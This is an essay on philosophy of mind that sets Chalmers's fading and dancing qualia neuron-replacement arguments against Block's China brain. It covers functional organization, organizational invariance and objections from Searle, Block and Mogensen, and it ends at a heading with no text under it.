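# Fading and Dancing Qualia against the China Brain: Neuron Replacement, Functional Organization and Conflicting Intuitions about Consciousness

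## The two thought experiments and why they conflict

Philosophers of mind disagree about whether consciousness depends on what a brain is made of or only on how its parts work together, and two thought experiments support opposite answers. In the neuron swap, which David Chalmers put to its best-known use in the 1990s, a surgeon replaces a person's brain cells one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. It is hard to believe that the person's experience could fade while everything they think and say about it stays the same, so the brain's organization seems to be enough for consciousness. In Ned Block's China brain, from 1978, a billion people with two-way radios reproduce the workings of a single mind. Organization seems not to be enough here, because it is hard to believe that the crowd as a whole feels anything. These intuitions conflict because a surgeon who can replace neurons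 with chips could, in principle, also replace them with people using radios.

### Experience and functional organization

There is something it is like to have a toothache, see red or feel an itch. Philosophers use "qualia" for the aspects of a mental state that make up what it is like to be in it. Saying that a state has qualia need only mean that it feels a certain way. Speaks (2006) warns in *Functionalism and qualia* that the word can suggest mysterious extra items alongside our mental states. Experience in this sense is distinct from what people do and report, though the two normally go together.

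Functionalism, as Block defines it in *What is functionalism*, holds that mental states are constituted by their causal relations to one another, to sensory inputs and to behavioral outputs. Behaviorists had identified mental states with dispositions to behave, and the most influential version of physicalism identified them with brain states. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) gives a simple example. Suppose the whole truth about pain were that skin damage causes it, that it causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and that worry wrinkles the brow. Being in pain would then mean being in whatever state stands in those relations. The pattern of causes and effects is called a role, and the mechanism that fills it is the role's realizer. Block adds that one could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a tape-recorded "ouch" that fits the pattern but feels nothing, so a serious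 functionalist needs a far richer theory.

The neuron swap requires a more exact notion of functional organization, which Chalmers (1995) gives in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Specifying a functional organization means giving a number of components, a number of possible states for each component, and a set of dependency rules. The rules determine each component's next state from the present states of all the components and any outside input, and they determine the outputs from the components' states. The specification leaves open what the components are and what their states consist of.

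A toy system with three components, A, B and C, illustrates this. Each component is either on or off. At each tick of a clock, a signal may arrive from outside. If it does, A is on at the next tick; otherwise A is off. B and C change according to the following table, and a bell rings whenever C is on.

| A now | B now | B at the next tick | C at the next tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | off |
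| off | on | on | off |
| on | off | on | off |
| on | on | off | on |

At first, everything is off. A signal turns A on, and A then turns B on, which stays on. When another signal turns A on, B is already on, so C comes on, the bell rings and B turns off. The bell therefore rings at every second signal. The same input has different effects depending on the system's internal state, and functionalists distinguish themselves from behaviorists by this dependence.

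An engineer could build this system from small clusters of neurons, circuits on a chip, or three people with lamps. The person with lamp B only has to switch it on or off whenever lamp A was lit at the last tick, and the person with lamp C lights it only if both of the others were lit. Neither has to know that the group is counting signals. All these arrangements realize the same organization, provided that their parts depend on one another as the table requires. Block stresses that a system's organization at a given moment includes what it would have done had the input or the state been different. Three lamps that flashed in the right order only because they were playing back a recording would therefore not realize this organization.

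A system has many organizations, depending on how finely one divides it. Divided into three components each, the people and the chip match exactly, even though the brain of the person who keeps lamp B has an organization that no circuit on the chip shares. Chalmers counts a match as relevant only if the grain is fine enough to determine a system's actual and possible behavior. Treating a brain as two interacting hemispheres is too coarse. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough, and a coarser level might be.

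Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share their organization at such a grain and are in corresponding states. The second condition is needed because two copies of the toy system, one with B on and the other with B off, obey the same table but ring at different signals. Chalmers gives the example of a sleeping twin, who may have his organization but certainly lacks his experiences.

### What kind of possibility is at issue

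Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experience as the original. It could fail in two ways. An isomorph might have no experience at all, which is called absent qualia, and the China brain is the standard example. Or it might have different experiences, such as blue where the original has red, which is called inverted qualia. The idea of inverted qualia is much older than functionalism, and Speaks traces it to John Locke, who imagined that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, without either man ever being able to find out.

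Most people can imagine both failures without contradiction, and Chalmers grants that they may be logically possible. But he denies that they are naturally possible, meaning possible under the actual laws of nature. He points out that being able to conceive of a world without relativity is no evidence against Einstein's theory. Similarly, being able to conceive of a crowd without feelings is no evidence about whether a real crowd with the right organization would have them.

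This restriction lets people with opposed metaphysical views accept the same principle. Chalmers separates how strong the link is between physical processes and experience from what form it takes. A physicalist holds that experience is nothing over and above the physical process, while a property dualist holds that it is something further, which arises from the process under a law as basic as gravity. Either can accept that the physical feature that matters is organization rather than chemistry. Chalmers calls the resulting position nonreductive functionalism. It holds that organization guarantees experience in the actual world, whether or not experience is identical to organization.

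Block was attacking a different claim, that pain is identical to a functional state. That identity fails if the state could exist without pain in any possible circumstances, including ones that our laws of nature exclude. Block notes that his argument requires only this wider kind of possibility, which philosophers call metaphysical possibility. He and Chalmers could therefore both be right, with Block refuting an identity and Chalmers defending a law of nature. This reconciliation is limited, however, because many who find it absurd that the China brain could feel anything mean that it would feel nothing if someone actually built it, and Block himself thinks it far from obvious that the system is physically impossible. On that reading, the China brain is also a counterexample to Chalmers's law.

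### The swap, the crowd and their forerunners

Chalmers first supposes that a silicon isomorph of his own brain, which he names Robot, has no experience. He then imagines a series of intermediate systems. In the first, a chip replaces a single neuron, with transducers to convert the brain's electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. In the next, chips replace two neighboring neurons and exchange signals directly. The silicon region grows until no neurons are left. Every system in the series behaves as he does, and he asks what it is like to be the ones in the middle.

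Block's crowd works outside an artificial body and is connected to it by radio. Each citizen follows a trivial rule, like those that govern the lamps in the toy system, and for an hour the crowd and body together are functionally equivalent to a human being. Block reports a "prima facie doubt" that there is anything it is like to be this system, meaning a doubt that stands unless someone gives a reason to dismiss it.

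Replacement cases are older than Chalmers's paper. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal remarked in passing that a synthetic substitute for a brain cell would not break the continuity of consciousness. He gave no argument for this; he wanted to show how a brain might last forever. Block's own paper also contains a gradual replacement. He imagines tiny people who mimic ordinary matter by flying ships the size of electrons and protons. A human colonist eats and breathes the imitation matter for some years until it makes up most of the colonist's body. Block thinks the colonist would feel pain as before, since nothing in the electrochemistry of the synapses has changed. His judgment evidently depends on what the little people are doing, not on their mere presence inside a head.

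The chip-for-neuron version appeared in Pylyshyn's *The "Causal Power" of Machines* (1980), a reply to John Searle, who had argued that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. Pylyshyn took Searle's view to imply that if chips with the same inputs and outputs gradually replaced your brain cells, you would go on talking exactly as you do now but would "eventually stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn was writing about meaning rather than qualia, but he used the structure of the later argument. He held function fixed, changed the material, and asked what would be lost. Chalmers also credits Savitt, who wrote another reply to Searle in the early 1980s, and Cuda, who wrote *Against Neural Chauvinism* (1985).

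Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) shares features with both the neuron swap and the China Brain. Scientists keep a dying man's brain in a bath, where a drunken watchman accidentally splits it into its two hemispheres. The scientists and their successors keep dividing the halves, until after ten centuries billions of people across the galaxy each tend one neuron. Unlike in the neuron swap, neurons are only ever replaced by other neurons of the same type. Early in the story, the scientists also give up the idea of sending signals between the parts and instead feed each part a program of impulses prepared in advance. From then on the neurons fire in the right pattern without affecting one another, like the lamps that play back a recording. The scattered brain is therefore no longer an isomorph of the original by Chalmers's definition, so organizational invariance has no bearing on whether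 the dead man's pleasures continue.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

The conflict between the swap and the crowd comes down to four claims, each of which is attractive by itself.

1. A China brain that copies a human brain at fine grain has no experience.
2. A series of small swaps, each of which preserves function, leads from a person to that China brain.
3. Along such a series experience does not go from rich to nothing at one step, so if it disappears it passes through faded stages.
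4. A rational, attentive and unimpaired subject is not massively wrong about their own experience.

Claim (1) goes somewhat beyond Block's original doubt. His citizens carry out the entries of an abstract table of states, and none of them has to stand in for a neuron. Chalmers puts the number of neurons at a hundred billion, so a copy with one person per neuron would need a hundred times Block's crowd of a billion. Someone could doubt that the original crowd is conscious but be less sure about the finer copy. Still, most people who share Block's doubt do not seem to doubt any less as the crowd gets larger and better organized.

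To see the contradiction, suppose a woman is at a basketball game (the setting is Chalmers's). She is alert and sane, and she correctly judges that the players' uniforms look bright red and yellow to her. By (2), a line of her functional isomorphs runs from her to the China brain. By (1), the China brain experiences nothing, so experience like hers must disappear somewhere along the line. By (3), it does not disappear all at once, so some subject on the line, whom Chalmers calls Joe, is still conscious but has badly faded experience. Joe sees a tepid pink where the woman sees bright red, and he hears the roar of the fans as a distant rumble.

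Joe has the same functional organization as the woman, so he does what she does. He exclaims at the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. If judgment is a matter of function, he also sincerely judges that his experience is vivid and loud, and he is wrong about nearly all of it. Yet he reasons as well as she does and attends just as closely. By (4), there can be no such subject, so at least one of the claims must be false.

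The derivation makes two further assumptions. The first is that functional organization determines a subject's judgments, so Joe cannot secretly believe the truth. The second is that it also determines whether a subject is rational and unimpaired, so Joe counts as healthy if the woman does. Anyone who rejects either assumption can keep all four numbered claims, but must then explain how a belief or a defect could be present without affecting how the system works.

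Chalmers rejects (1). He accepts that a suitably organized population would be conscious. To the objection that this seems absurd, he replies that a mass of neurons seems no more likely to produce experience, "and yet it happens". He claims to have shown that the alternatives are harder to accept than people had supposed, but not to have proved his own view.

Others give up (2). Mogensen (2025), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, cites Godfrey-Smith and Cao for the hypothesis that, under the actual laws of nature, nothing without neurons and their supporting cells could be an isomorph of a conscious brain. Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance would survive this, because it is a conditional claim about whatever isomorphs there are, even if none are made of silicon or crowds. The hypothesis also makes (1) uninteresting, since there would be no fine-grained China brain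 to lack experience.

Claim (3) also has opponents. Mogensen reports that Sebastián and Martínez defend a sudden loss of experience, using a mathematical model in which vividness collapses once too few neurons are working. Mogensen's own proposal starts from the biological view that consciousness depends on the brain's living mechanisms as well as the functions they carry out. It is vague how much of a brain one can replace before it stops being a brain. So in the middle of the series, he argues, it may be indeterminate whether the subject still has the original vivid experience, but determinate that the subject has no other. Experience would then disappear without definitely having faded at any stage, and Joe, as Chalmers describes him, would never exist.

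Critics of (4) mostly attack the two further assumptions. Searle, in a 1992 passage that Chalmers quotes, imagines a patient who knows he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. The patient's experience fades and he makes no mistake about it, so his beliefs no longer match his functional organization. Block, in 2023 work that Mogensen discusses, objects instead to Chalmers's claim that Joe has no pathology. The processes Joe relies on to know his own experience are misfiring completely, which on a natural reading is a pathology, even if a neurologist who tested him would find nothing wrong.

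## The fading qualia argument

Chalmers argues by reductio ad absurdum. He assumes that an isomorph of a conscious person could lack experience, and tries to show that this leads to something much harder to believe than a conscious machine. He made the argument in his 1995 paper and expanded it, with replies to objections, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Speaks's student handout *Fading qualia and dancing qualia* (2018) reduces it to two premises: if absent qualia are possible, so are fading qualia, and fading qualia are not possible. Both premises need arguments of their own, and with those included the reasoning goes as follows.

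1. Suppose that absent qualia are naturally possible. Then Robot, the silicon isomorph of Chalmers, could exist and have no experience.
2. A series of systems connects Chalmers to Robot. Neighbors in the series differ by one very small replacement, and every system in it is a functional isomorph of Chalmers.
3. Since Chalmers has rich experience and Robot has none, either rich experience disappears entirely at one step, or some system in between is conscious but has badly faded experience.
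4. Rich experience does not disappear entirely at one step.
5. A conscious isomorph with badly faded experience would be wrong about nearly everything it experiences, although it is rational and its cognitive mechanisms are unimpaired.
6. No such being is naturally possible.
7. So the supposition in premise 1 is false, and absent qualia are not naturally possible.

Chalmers grants that a rational being could, without contradiction, be wholly wrong about its own experience. Premises 4 and 6 are therefore judgments about how the actual world probably works.

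### From the first chip to Robot

Chalmers uses silicon only as an example. If some isomorph lacked experience, a difference other than organization would have to be responsible, and he picks the difference between chips and neurons to have something definite to imagine.

The first chip only has to respond to neighboring cells and affect them as the neuron did. In the book, Chalmers adds that the chip could simulate the neuron's inner processes or look up the right output in a stored table. Either works because a neuron counts as a single component of the organization, and its inner workings matter only through their effects on the rest. If the glial cells, which support the neurons, turn out to affect processing, they are also components, and the surgeon replaces them too.

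Linking neighboring chips directly, as in Robot, removes chemistry from their connections, so the first chip doesn't have to convert its digital result into chemicals for the second to convert back. As the silicon region grows, biochemistry remains only in the surviving neurons and along their border with the chips, and by the end none of it plays an essential part. If the chips had kept exchanging chemicals, the final system would still have had something like the chemistry of the synapses, which Block relied on when he judged that his colonist would continue to feel pain. Someone who thinks this chemistry produces experience could then have accepted the whole series without conceding anything about Robot.

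### Why experience would not vanish at one step

If rich experience disappeared when the surgeon replaced one particular neuron, the surgeon could make a whole field of experience disappear and return by switching between that neuron and its chip. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre, but it is the weakest of his points, and he left it out of the book. Mogensen notes that some researchers take ordinary experience to consist of discrete frames with gaps between them. People would not notice the gaps, because they would have no experience during them.

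Chalmers's main objection to qualia disappearing suddenly is that some law of nature would have to connect rich experience with a certain proportion of neurons, and no experience with a proportion smaller by one cell. He knows of no fundamental law with such a jump, and placing it at 50 percent, 25 percent or anywhere else would be arbitrary. Replacing whole neurons makes every step a jump of some size, but the surgeon can also replace a neuron a few molecules at a time. Then either replacing a few molecules eliminates a full field of experience, which is even harder to believe, or experience dims while the surgeon replaces this one cell, which means that qualia fade after all.

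In a footnote, Chalmers considers an analogy from nonlinear dynamics, where a tiny change in one quantity can produce a huge change in another. For example, a tiny difference in the initial push determines whether a pencil balanced on its point is lying to the left or to the right a few seconds later. The dependence is still continuous, because at any given moment, some intermediate push would have left the pencil at each angle in between. If experience depended on neurons in this way, some intermediate replacement would produce intermediate experience, so qualia would still fade. Chalmers adds that sensitive dependence in nature generally comes from many gradual dependences acting together, and that no combination of continuous relations yields a discontinuous one. A sudden disappearance would therefore require a discontinuity in a fundamental law.

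Experience could still fade quickly, because a continuous law could be so steep that nearly all the fading took place while a single neuron was being replaced. Joe, the conscious isomorph with faded experience, would then exist only while the surgeon was partway through replacing that neuron. This is enough for Chalmers, who needs just one such system, but the half-replaced neuron must still be performing its function at that moment.

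Chalmers excludes only large jumps in experience. He allows that a small step might take a system from very faint experience to none, so he denies that his argument resembles the paradox which concludes that a single grain of sand is a heap.

### Joe and his mistakes

At the basketball game, Joe sees tepid pink where Chalmers would see bright red, and he has only the mildest twinge where Chalmers would have a throbbing headache. He has also lost distinctions between colors, so he claims to see many subtly different shades of red when a lot of them are the same in his experience. Chalmers argues that if every distinction survived until all vanished together, this would be another case of sudden disappearance.

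Chalmers bases his objection on Joe rather than Robot, although Robot makes the same claims with no experience at all. He concedes that a system without experience might well be that misguided, because in a sense nobody is there to be wrong. Joe, however, is conscious, and he is wrong about an experience he is having.

To show that such a being is not naturally possible, Chalmers generalizes from familiar cases. Conscious beings with the necessary concepts can normally judge their own experiences accurately unless they are distracted or irrational. He does not count patients who deny their own blindness as exceptions, because the way they form beliefs is impaired.

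In the book, this generalization is part of a larger principle. Chalmers argues that information is conscious when it is directly available to control what a system does and reports, and that the structure of experience mirrors the structure of that information. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue in *Let's Dance!* that this coherence between consciousness and cognition is a background assumption of his companion argument about dancing qualia, and he relies on it here too. Nobody can test it directly, because there is no "experience meter" to check reports against. But Chalmers notes that scientists assume something like it whenever they treat a subject's report as evidence of experience. This supports the principle, though all the evidence comes from creatures with living brains. Someone who thinks that living cells matter can accept the principle for those creatures and doubt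 that it applies to Joe.

Experience fades when someone falls asleep, and it presumably gets poorer as one goes back in evolution from people to trilobites, but function changes in these cases too. A drowsy person does not judge that they are wide awake and having intense experiences, unless they have started to dream, in which case they may well be having intense experiences. A dog's experience of color is less rich than ours, and its visual system is worse at telling colors apart. Joe's visual system, however, distinguishes wavelengths as finely as ever, and he judges that he experiences the differences. Drowsiness is therefore no precedent for Joe. If anything, it supports Chalmers's generalization, since judgment changes along with experience as a person falls asleep.

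Chalmers also answers the objection that his argument proves too much. A similar series could run from a person to a system that only behaves like one, such as Block's look-up table, which stores an output for every pattern of inputs. If the same reasoning applied, the table would be conscious, which seems wrong. Chalmers replies that systems which share only their behavior need not share their judgments. A perfect actor can exclaim about the bright uniforms without making the corresponding judgment, so the systems in the middle of this series need not be mistaken about anything.

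Chalmers also doubts that small steps could lead from a person to the table, but this point is weaker. He allows a single chip to work from a stored table, and an engineer could in principle extend that table to cover a second neuron, then a third, until it covered the whole brain. Doing so, however, would destroy the neurons' organization along the way, and with it any guarantee that the judgments stay the same. His defense therefore depends on the link between organization and judgment, which John Searle's patient seems to break.

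### Searle's patient

The passage that Chalmers quotes comes from *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where Searle gives one story three possible endings. A patient's brain is deteriorating and he is slowly going blind. As a last resort, his doctors plug silicon chips into his visual cortex, and his sight returns. The deterioration continues, and the doctors keep adding chips until he can hear the chips rattling when he shakes his head. In one ending, his mental life goes on exactly as before. In another, it also goes on, but he gradually loses the ability to move and listens to the doctors discussing whether to unplug him.

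Chalmers considers the remaining ending, in which the patient wants to cry out that he is going blind while his own voice reports a red object. His experience shrinks to nothing while observers think he is fine. If Joe were like this patient, he would fit the rule that rational subjects can judge their own experiences correctly.

Chalmers replies that an unchanged organization has no room for the patient's new belief that he cannot see, his desire to cry out, or his feeling of amazement. On any view short of a very strong dualism, states like these must make some difference to how the system works, even if the difference never reaches behavior. Chalmers cannot find such a difference in the remaining neurons, which are doing exactly what they did when they helped to support the thought "Nice basketball game". The chips are an unlikely source too, since Searle would hardly want to say that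 silicon is producing the new thoughts. If neurons and chips somehow produced them by interacting, they would have to do so without altering any of the processing, which Chalmers regards as magic.

That leaves a law under which the same organization produces the thought "pretty colors!" in neurons and "Alas!" in silicon. Chalmers grants that a change of material might just conceivably turn a few experiences from red to blue, but he thinks it is a much larger change for a contented fan to start believing he is stuck in a horror movie.

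His case is stronger than he makes it, because the patient's new beliefs are also true. The patient realizes that his sight is failing just as it fails. Yet his surviving neurons receive the same signals they would have received from healthy tissue, so those signals carry no information about the loss. Either the loss of experience itself affects these neurons, in which case the processing changes and the patient is no longer an isomorph, or it does not, and his beliefs are true only by coincidence.

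Searle stipulates only that the chips duplicate the input-output functions of the nervous system as a whole, so he does not describe an isomorph. He also supposes that the regions responsible for consciousness, perhaps the reticular formation in the brainstem, are gradually breaking down. Some surviving part of the brain could then be working quite differently from before while the chips controlled the patient's mouth. His panic could occur in that part, but organizational invariance would not apply to him, just as Chalmers says it does not apply to the patient who becomes paralyzed.

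Searle offers the three endings only as logical possibilities, to show that consciousness and behavior have no conceptual connection. He thinks it empirically absurd that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons. The panicking patient is a good counterexample to behaviorism, but he would count against Chalmers only if he were naturally possible in a system that matches the original neuron by neuron.

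### Does the reply need a functional account of belief?

Chalmers writes that Joe will judge his experience to be vivid "on a functional construal of judgment", which means that a judgment is a state with a certain causal role. Searle rejects all such accounts. In *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, a review of Chalmers's book, Searle (1997) accuses him of begging the question. Searle imagines a robot that has the functional organization of a conscious being but nothing like the brain processes that cause consciousness, and he says the argument does not show that this is impossible. But this machine is Robot, which Chalmers has already supposed to exist for the sake of argument. Anyone who thinks Robot is possible has to say what it is like to be the systems in between, and Searle's review does not discuss them.

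Searle made a better point when the dispute continued in *'Consciousness and the Philosophers'* (Chalmers and Searle 1997). Chalmers had summarized his argument by saying that if organization did not fix experience, there could be massive changes in experience that the subject could never notice. Searle replied that "notice" here refers only to the behavior associated with noticing and the nonconscious organization that produces it. If conscious noticing is something else, the subject might notice the change. Ruling this out assumes the match between consciousness and function that Chalmers set out to establish.

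Chalmers answered on his website that he had argued for the match by showing that the alternative requires a bizarre and arbitrary law connecting physical states with beliefs. He also rejected Searle's counterexample of patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome who are completely paralyzed but fully conscious. Searle thought that these patients had the same functional organization as unconscious people. Chalmers pointed out that the two groups share only their behavior, since much goes on in the patients' heads that does not go on in an unconscious person's.

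The "no room" reply requires only that, in the actual world, two systems with the same organization do not differ in their beliefs as drastically as the contented fan and the panicking patient. Someone can accept this without accepting the full functionalist view that a belief is nothing but a causal role, and can still think that beliefs about experience depend partly on the experience itself.

In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, Chalmers (2003) imagines two scientists who have only ever seen in black and white and who now see red things for the first time. They are physically and functionally identical, but one has a red experience where the other has a green one. Each attends to the new quality and forms a concept of it. Because the quality partly constitutes the concept, the two scientists come to believe different things about what it is like to see a tomato. Chalmers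 claims only that such a pair is conceivable, so he is not giving up organizational invariance.

This account makes some of Joe's beliefs true. When he attends to his tepid pink and thinks that his experience is like *this*, the pink helps to constitute his concept, and he is right. So, contrary to what Chalmers said, Joe is not wrong about everything. But if he judges that two stripes on a uniform look different to him when they look the same, he is wrong whichever color his concepts pick out, because his mistake is about whether he experiences any difference at all. Joe's lost distinctions are therefore an important part of the case against him. The account does not rescue Searle's patient either, because it lets an existing belief have a different content, whereas the patient needs additional states, such as amazement and a wish to cry out.

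Searle's own view of the mind suggests another way to resist the argument. He holds that only systems capable of consciousness have any psychology at all, and that we understand even unconscious beliefs as ones that could have been conscious. Someone who shares this view might say that Joe's beliefs fade along with his experience, so that by the middle of the series he still says his experience is vivid but no longer judges that it is. Joe would then be neither secretly right nor massively wrong. But he would form no judgment about what he was experiencing, even though he was still conscious and the processes that normally produce judgments were running as usual. This is almost as strange as a false judgment. Without a functional account of belief, then, Chalmers cannot insist that Joe is mistaken, but he can still object that a rational, attentive subject would be badly out of touch with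 his own experience.

### How much Chalmers claims

Chalmers calls this a plausibility argument. He thinks proof is generally unavailable for claims about consciousness, since nobody can even disprove the hypothesis that there is only one conscious being. He compares the argument to Schrödinger's cat, which quantum mechanics seems to leave neither alive nor dead. That thought experiment does not settle which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, but every interpretation has to deal with it, and some do so better than others.

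Chalmers concludes in the paper that absent qualia are very unlikely to be possible, and in the book that they are almost certainly impossible. Even in the book, though, he says that an opponent who accepts fading qualia or sudden disappearance is "not obviously wrong". He thought then that the dancing qualia argument was stronger, but Mogensen reports that Chalmers now prefers the fading qualia argument.

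The reasoning may also apply to systems that are not exact isomorphs. Organizational invariance alone is compatible with the idea that only one person's organization gives rise to experience. Chalmers therefore suggests a second series that gradually changes a person's organization while the person stays rational and keeps most of their beliefs about their experience. Faded experience would be as puzzling there as it is in Joe, so systems whose organization is merely similar to a conscious person's are very likely conscious too. He also extends the original series by replacing the chips with people.

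The argument cannot show that Robot has the same experiences as Chalmers. Suppose that Robot sees blue where Chalmers sees red. The systems in between might then experience colors ranging from red to blue, perhaps including some that no human has ever seen. They need not be badly mistaken, since they could be right when they claimed to see a difference or have an intense experience. They would call their color "red" although Chalmers would not, but anyone who takes inverted qualia seriously has already accepted that. Joe was wrong about his experience because it had lost intensity and distinctions, and a change of hue need not remove either.

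## The dancing qualia argument

The fading qualia argument leaves open whether Robot sees blue where Chalmers sees red. Van Heuveln and colleagues point out that a general match between consciousness and cognition does not settle this either, because it only restricts which experiences can accompany a given set of judgments, and red and blue may suit the same judgments equally well. Although nobody can say what their red is like by itself, people can compare colors, so a person ought to notice if red turned into blue. Chalmers therefore bases his second argument on a case in which one person has both experiences in turn.

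### Finding two neighbors with different experiences

Chalmers assumes, in order to refute it, that inverted qualia are naturally possible. In his example, he sees red and his silicon isomorph sees blue. He then divides the replacement series between them into ten steps, each replacing another 10 percent of the brain with chips. Red and blue are too far apart for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other. So at least one pair of neighboring systems must have experiences different enough that a single person who had both would notice.

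A just-noticeable difference is the smallest difference between two experiences that a person can detect. Suppose the experiences at the two ends, red and blue, lie D just-noticeable differences apart, and n steps connect them. If every step were smaller than D/n, the steps would add up to less than D, so at least one step must cover D/n or more. If D is 100 and n is 10, some step covers at least 10 just-noticeable differences, which an attentive person could hardly miss.

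The argument does not depend on how experience changes along the way. If it changes evenly, each of the ten replacements changes it by 10, and if the first nine have no effect, the last changes it by 100. A detour through colors that no human has seen would only increase the total change. Chalmers therefore does not have to rule out sudden jumps here, although he had to in the fading qualia argument.

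The argument does not rule out very mild inversions, however. Chalmers's example is a dark red and a slightly darker red, with nine shades between them, where nobody can tell neighboring shades apart. D is then less than 10, so D/n is less than one, and every step may be too small to notice. A subject who noticed nothing would not be mistaken. How large an inversion the argument leaves possible depends on how much of the brain the surgeon replaces at each step.

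| Share of the brain replaced per step | Number of steps (n) | Minimum size of the largest step if D = 100 | Inversions that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 50 | D below 2 |
| 25 percent | 4 | 25 | D below 4 |
| 10 percent | 10 | 10 | D below 10 |
| 5 percent | 20 | 5 | D below 20 |
| one neuron | 100 billion | one billionth | all of them, in practice |

The second argument therefore cannot proceed neuron by neuron, but its steps cannot be too large either. If the surgeon replaced half of the brain at once, someone could reasonably say that this created a new person, whom nobody would expect to notice a change. Chalmers thinks that replacing 20 or 25 percent at once might still be acceptable.

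Chalmers narrows the loophole more effectively by choosing the right place to operate. If a small patch of visual cortex is responsible for most of color experience, the surgeon can replace the whole patch in a single step. Then n is 1, and even an inversion of one just-noticeable difference would be large enough for the argument. Chalmers thinks any smaller differences that remain would be too slight to be interesting. He also thinks it would be arbitrary if small inversions were naturally possible but large ones were not.

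### Switching between the circuits

For illustration, Chalmers makes himself one of the two neighbors and calls the other Bill. The only physical difference between them is that Bill has a silicon circuit in one small region where Chalmers has neurons, yet Bill sees blue. The arithmetic does not guarantee that either neighbor is an ordinary human, because the large step might come between a brain that is 80 percent silicon and one that is 90 percent silicon. The argument would then be about a subject with few living neurons, and its conclusion would seem less absurd to someone who doubts that such subjects know their own experience as well as humans do.

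The surgeon now installs a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup. The copy receives the same signals as the neural circuit, so the two always go through corresponding states, but a switch lets only one of them at a time affect the rest of the brain. Flipping the switch pushes the neural circuit's outgoing connections aside and attaches the silicon circuit's in their place.

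Before the flip, Chalmers presumably still sees red, because the backup circuit does nothing. For all the difference it makes to his processing, he writes, "I might as well have eaten it". After the flip, he is the same as Bill except for an idle neural circuit, which the surgeon could destroy. Bill sees blue, so Chalmers must now see the apple on his desk as blue. If the surgeon flips the switch back and forth, Chalmers's experience of the apple alternates between red and blue, and these alternating experiences are the dancing qualia.

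Yet he notices nothing, because both circuits have the same effects on the rest of his brain, which carries on as if nobody had touched the switch. He does not startle, exclaim or lose his train of thought. On a functional account of judgment, he makes no new judgment either. Chalmers answers those who reject such an account with the reply he gave to Searle, that an unchanged organization has no room for a new thought like "My qualia just flipped". If inverted qualia were naturally possible, a rational person could pay full attention to an apple while his experience of it changed from red to blue, and be unable to notice. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that inverted qualia are not naturally possible.

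He uses the same setup against absent qualia. Somewhere in the series leading to a Robot with no experience, there should be neighboring systems with vivid and tepid experiences, and switching between them would make one person's experience brighten and dim without his noticing. This version still depends on the claim that experience would not vanish all at once. If one of the neighboring systems had no experience, the switch would only produce gaps in experience that nobody could be expected to notice. In the original case, as Mogensen points out, the subject is conscious throughout. Mogensen's own proposal also avoids the problem, because none of his intermediate systems determinately has a different experience that the switch could introduce.

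Chalmers says that surgeons could in principle perform this experiment on him, and that we already know he would report a constant red and become even more convinced that organization determines experience. He admits that this would not be proof, but he says the evidence would be hard to dispute, which is too strong. People who believe in inverted qualia would predict the same report, since the two circuits have the same effects whether or not the experiences differ. The experiment would therefore show that the chip works, but it would not favor either side. Chalmers's case depends instead on the principle that rational, attentive people can notice large changes in their experience.

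One might go further and hold that this principle is true by definition, because a difference that its subject could never notice would not be a difference in qualia. Chalmers considers this controversial, though he thinks dancing qualia are only just logically possible. Even if it were right, it would show only that if one system with a certain organization has a certain experience, so does every other system with that organization. We know from our own case, not from logic, that at least one system has experience. The argument therefore cannot show that organization produces experience in every possible world.

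### Speed, history and attention

The switch cannot test every difference between isomorphs. If an isomorph ran much faster or slower than a human brain, a circuit taken from it would not work properly with the surrounding neurons. Chalmers would use a version of the isomorph adjusted to the right speed. Speed alone could still invert qualia, though he thinks it would be arbitrary if speed could do this and nothing else could. This limitation matters more for the China brain than for silicon, because people with radios would exchange signals far more slowly than neurons do. To switch between a piece of a brain and a piece of the crowd, someone would first have to slow the brain down or speed the crowd up.

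The switch also cannot test whether experience depends directly on a person's history, because flipping it does not change the past. For example, someone might suggest that a person born in the Southern Hemisphere sees green where a physical twin born in the North sees red. Chalmers accepts that the past affects experience by leaving traces in the brain. But the twins' brains are physically the same, so their birthplaces would have to affect their present experience directly, with nothing nearby to carry the influence. This gap does not affect the fading qualia argument, because a replacement series can run between systems with different histories.

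The principle about noticing also applies only to experiences that a person attends to. The switch might turn red to green at the edge of the visual field while the person concentrated on the center. Chalmers replies that the green would presumably have to turn back to red as soon as the person attended to it. Experience inside the focus of attention would then depend on organization alone, while experience outside it would depend on something else, which he calls theoretically unsatisfying "in the extreme". He concedes that all these hypotheses are coherent but rejects them as arbitrary.

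### Could our qualia be dancing now?

Chalmers also argues that accepting the possibility of dancing qualia leads to skepticism about our own experience. The molecules in a brain change constantly while its neurons keep performing the same functions. We would expect evolution to keep those functions stable, but not properties that make no functional difference. If experience depends on such properties, everyone's colors might be changing from moment to moment. We normally dismiss this idea because we think we would notice, but someone who accepts that dancing qualia are possible can no longer give that answer.

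Chalmers adds that if replacing neurons with silicon can alter experience, there is no principled reason why replacing molecules should not alter it too. Defenders of the biological view can reply with Mogensen's comparison of consciousness to water, which is essentially the liquid phase of H2O. If you swap some of the molecules in a glass of water for other water molecules, the glass still contains water, and if you swap some molecules in a neuron for others of the same kind, it is still a neuron. Someone who thinks that experience depends on living neurons can therefore expect color experiences to be stable in ordinary life but to change when silicon replaces the neurons.

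But they cannot support this expectation by pointing out that their colors seem stable, because on their own view colors would seem just as stable to a person whose qualia were dancing. They need an independent reason to think that experience depends on the presence of neurons and not on some finer detail of the chemistry, which might vary from moment to moment.

### One subject or two?

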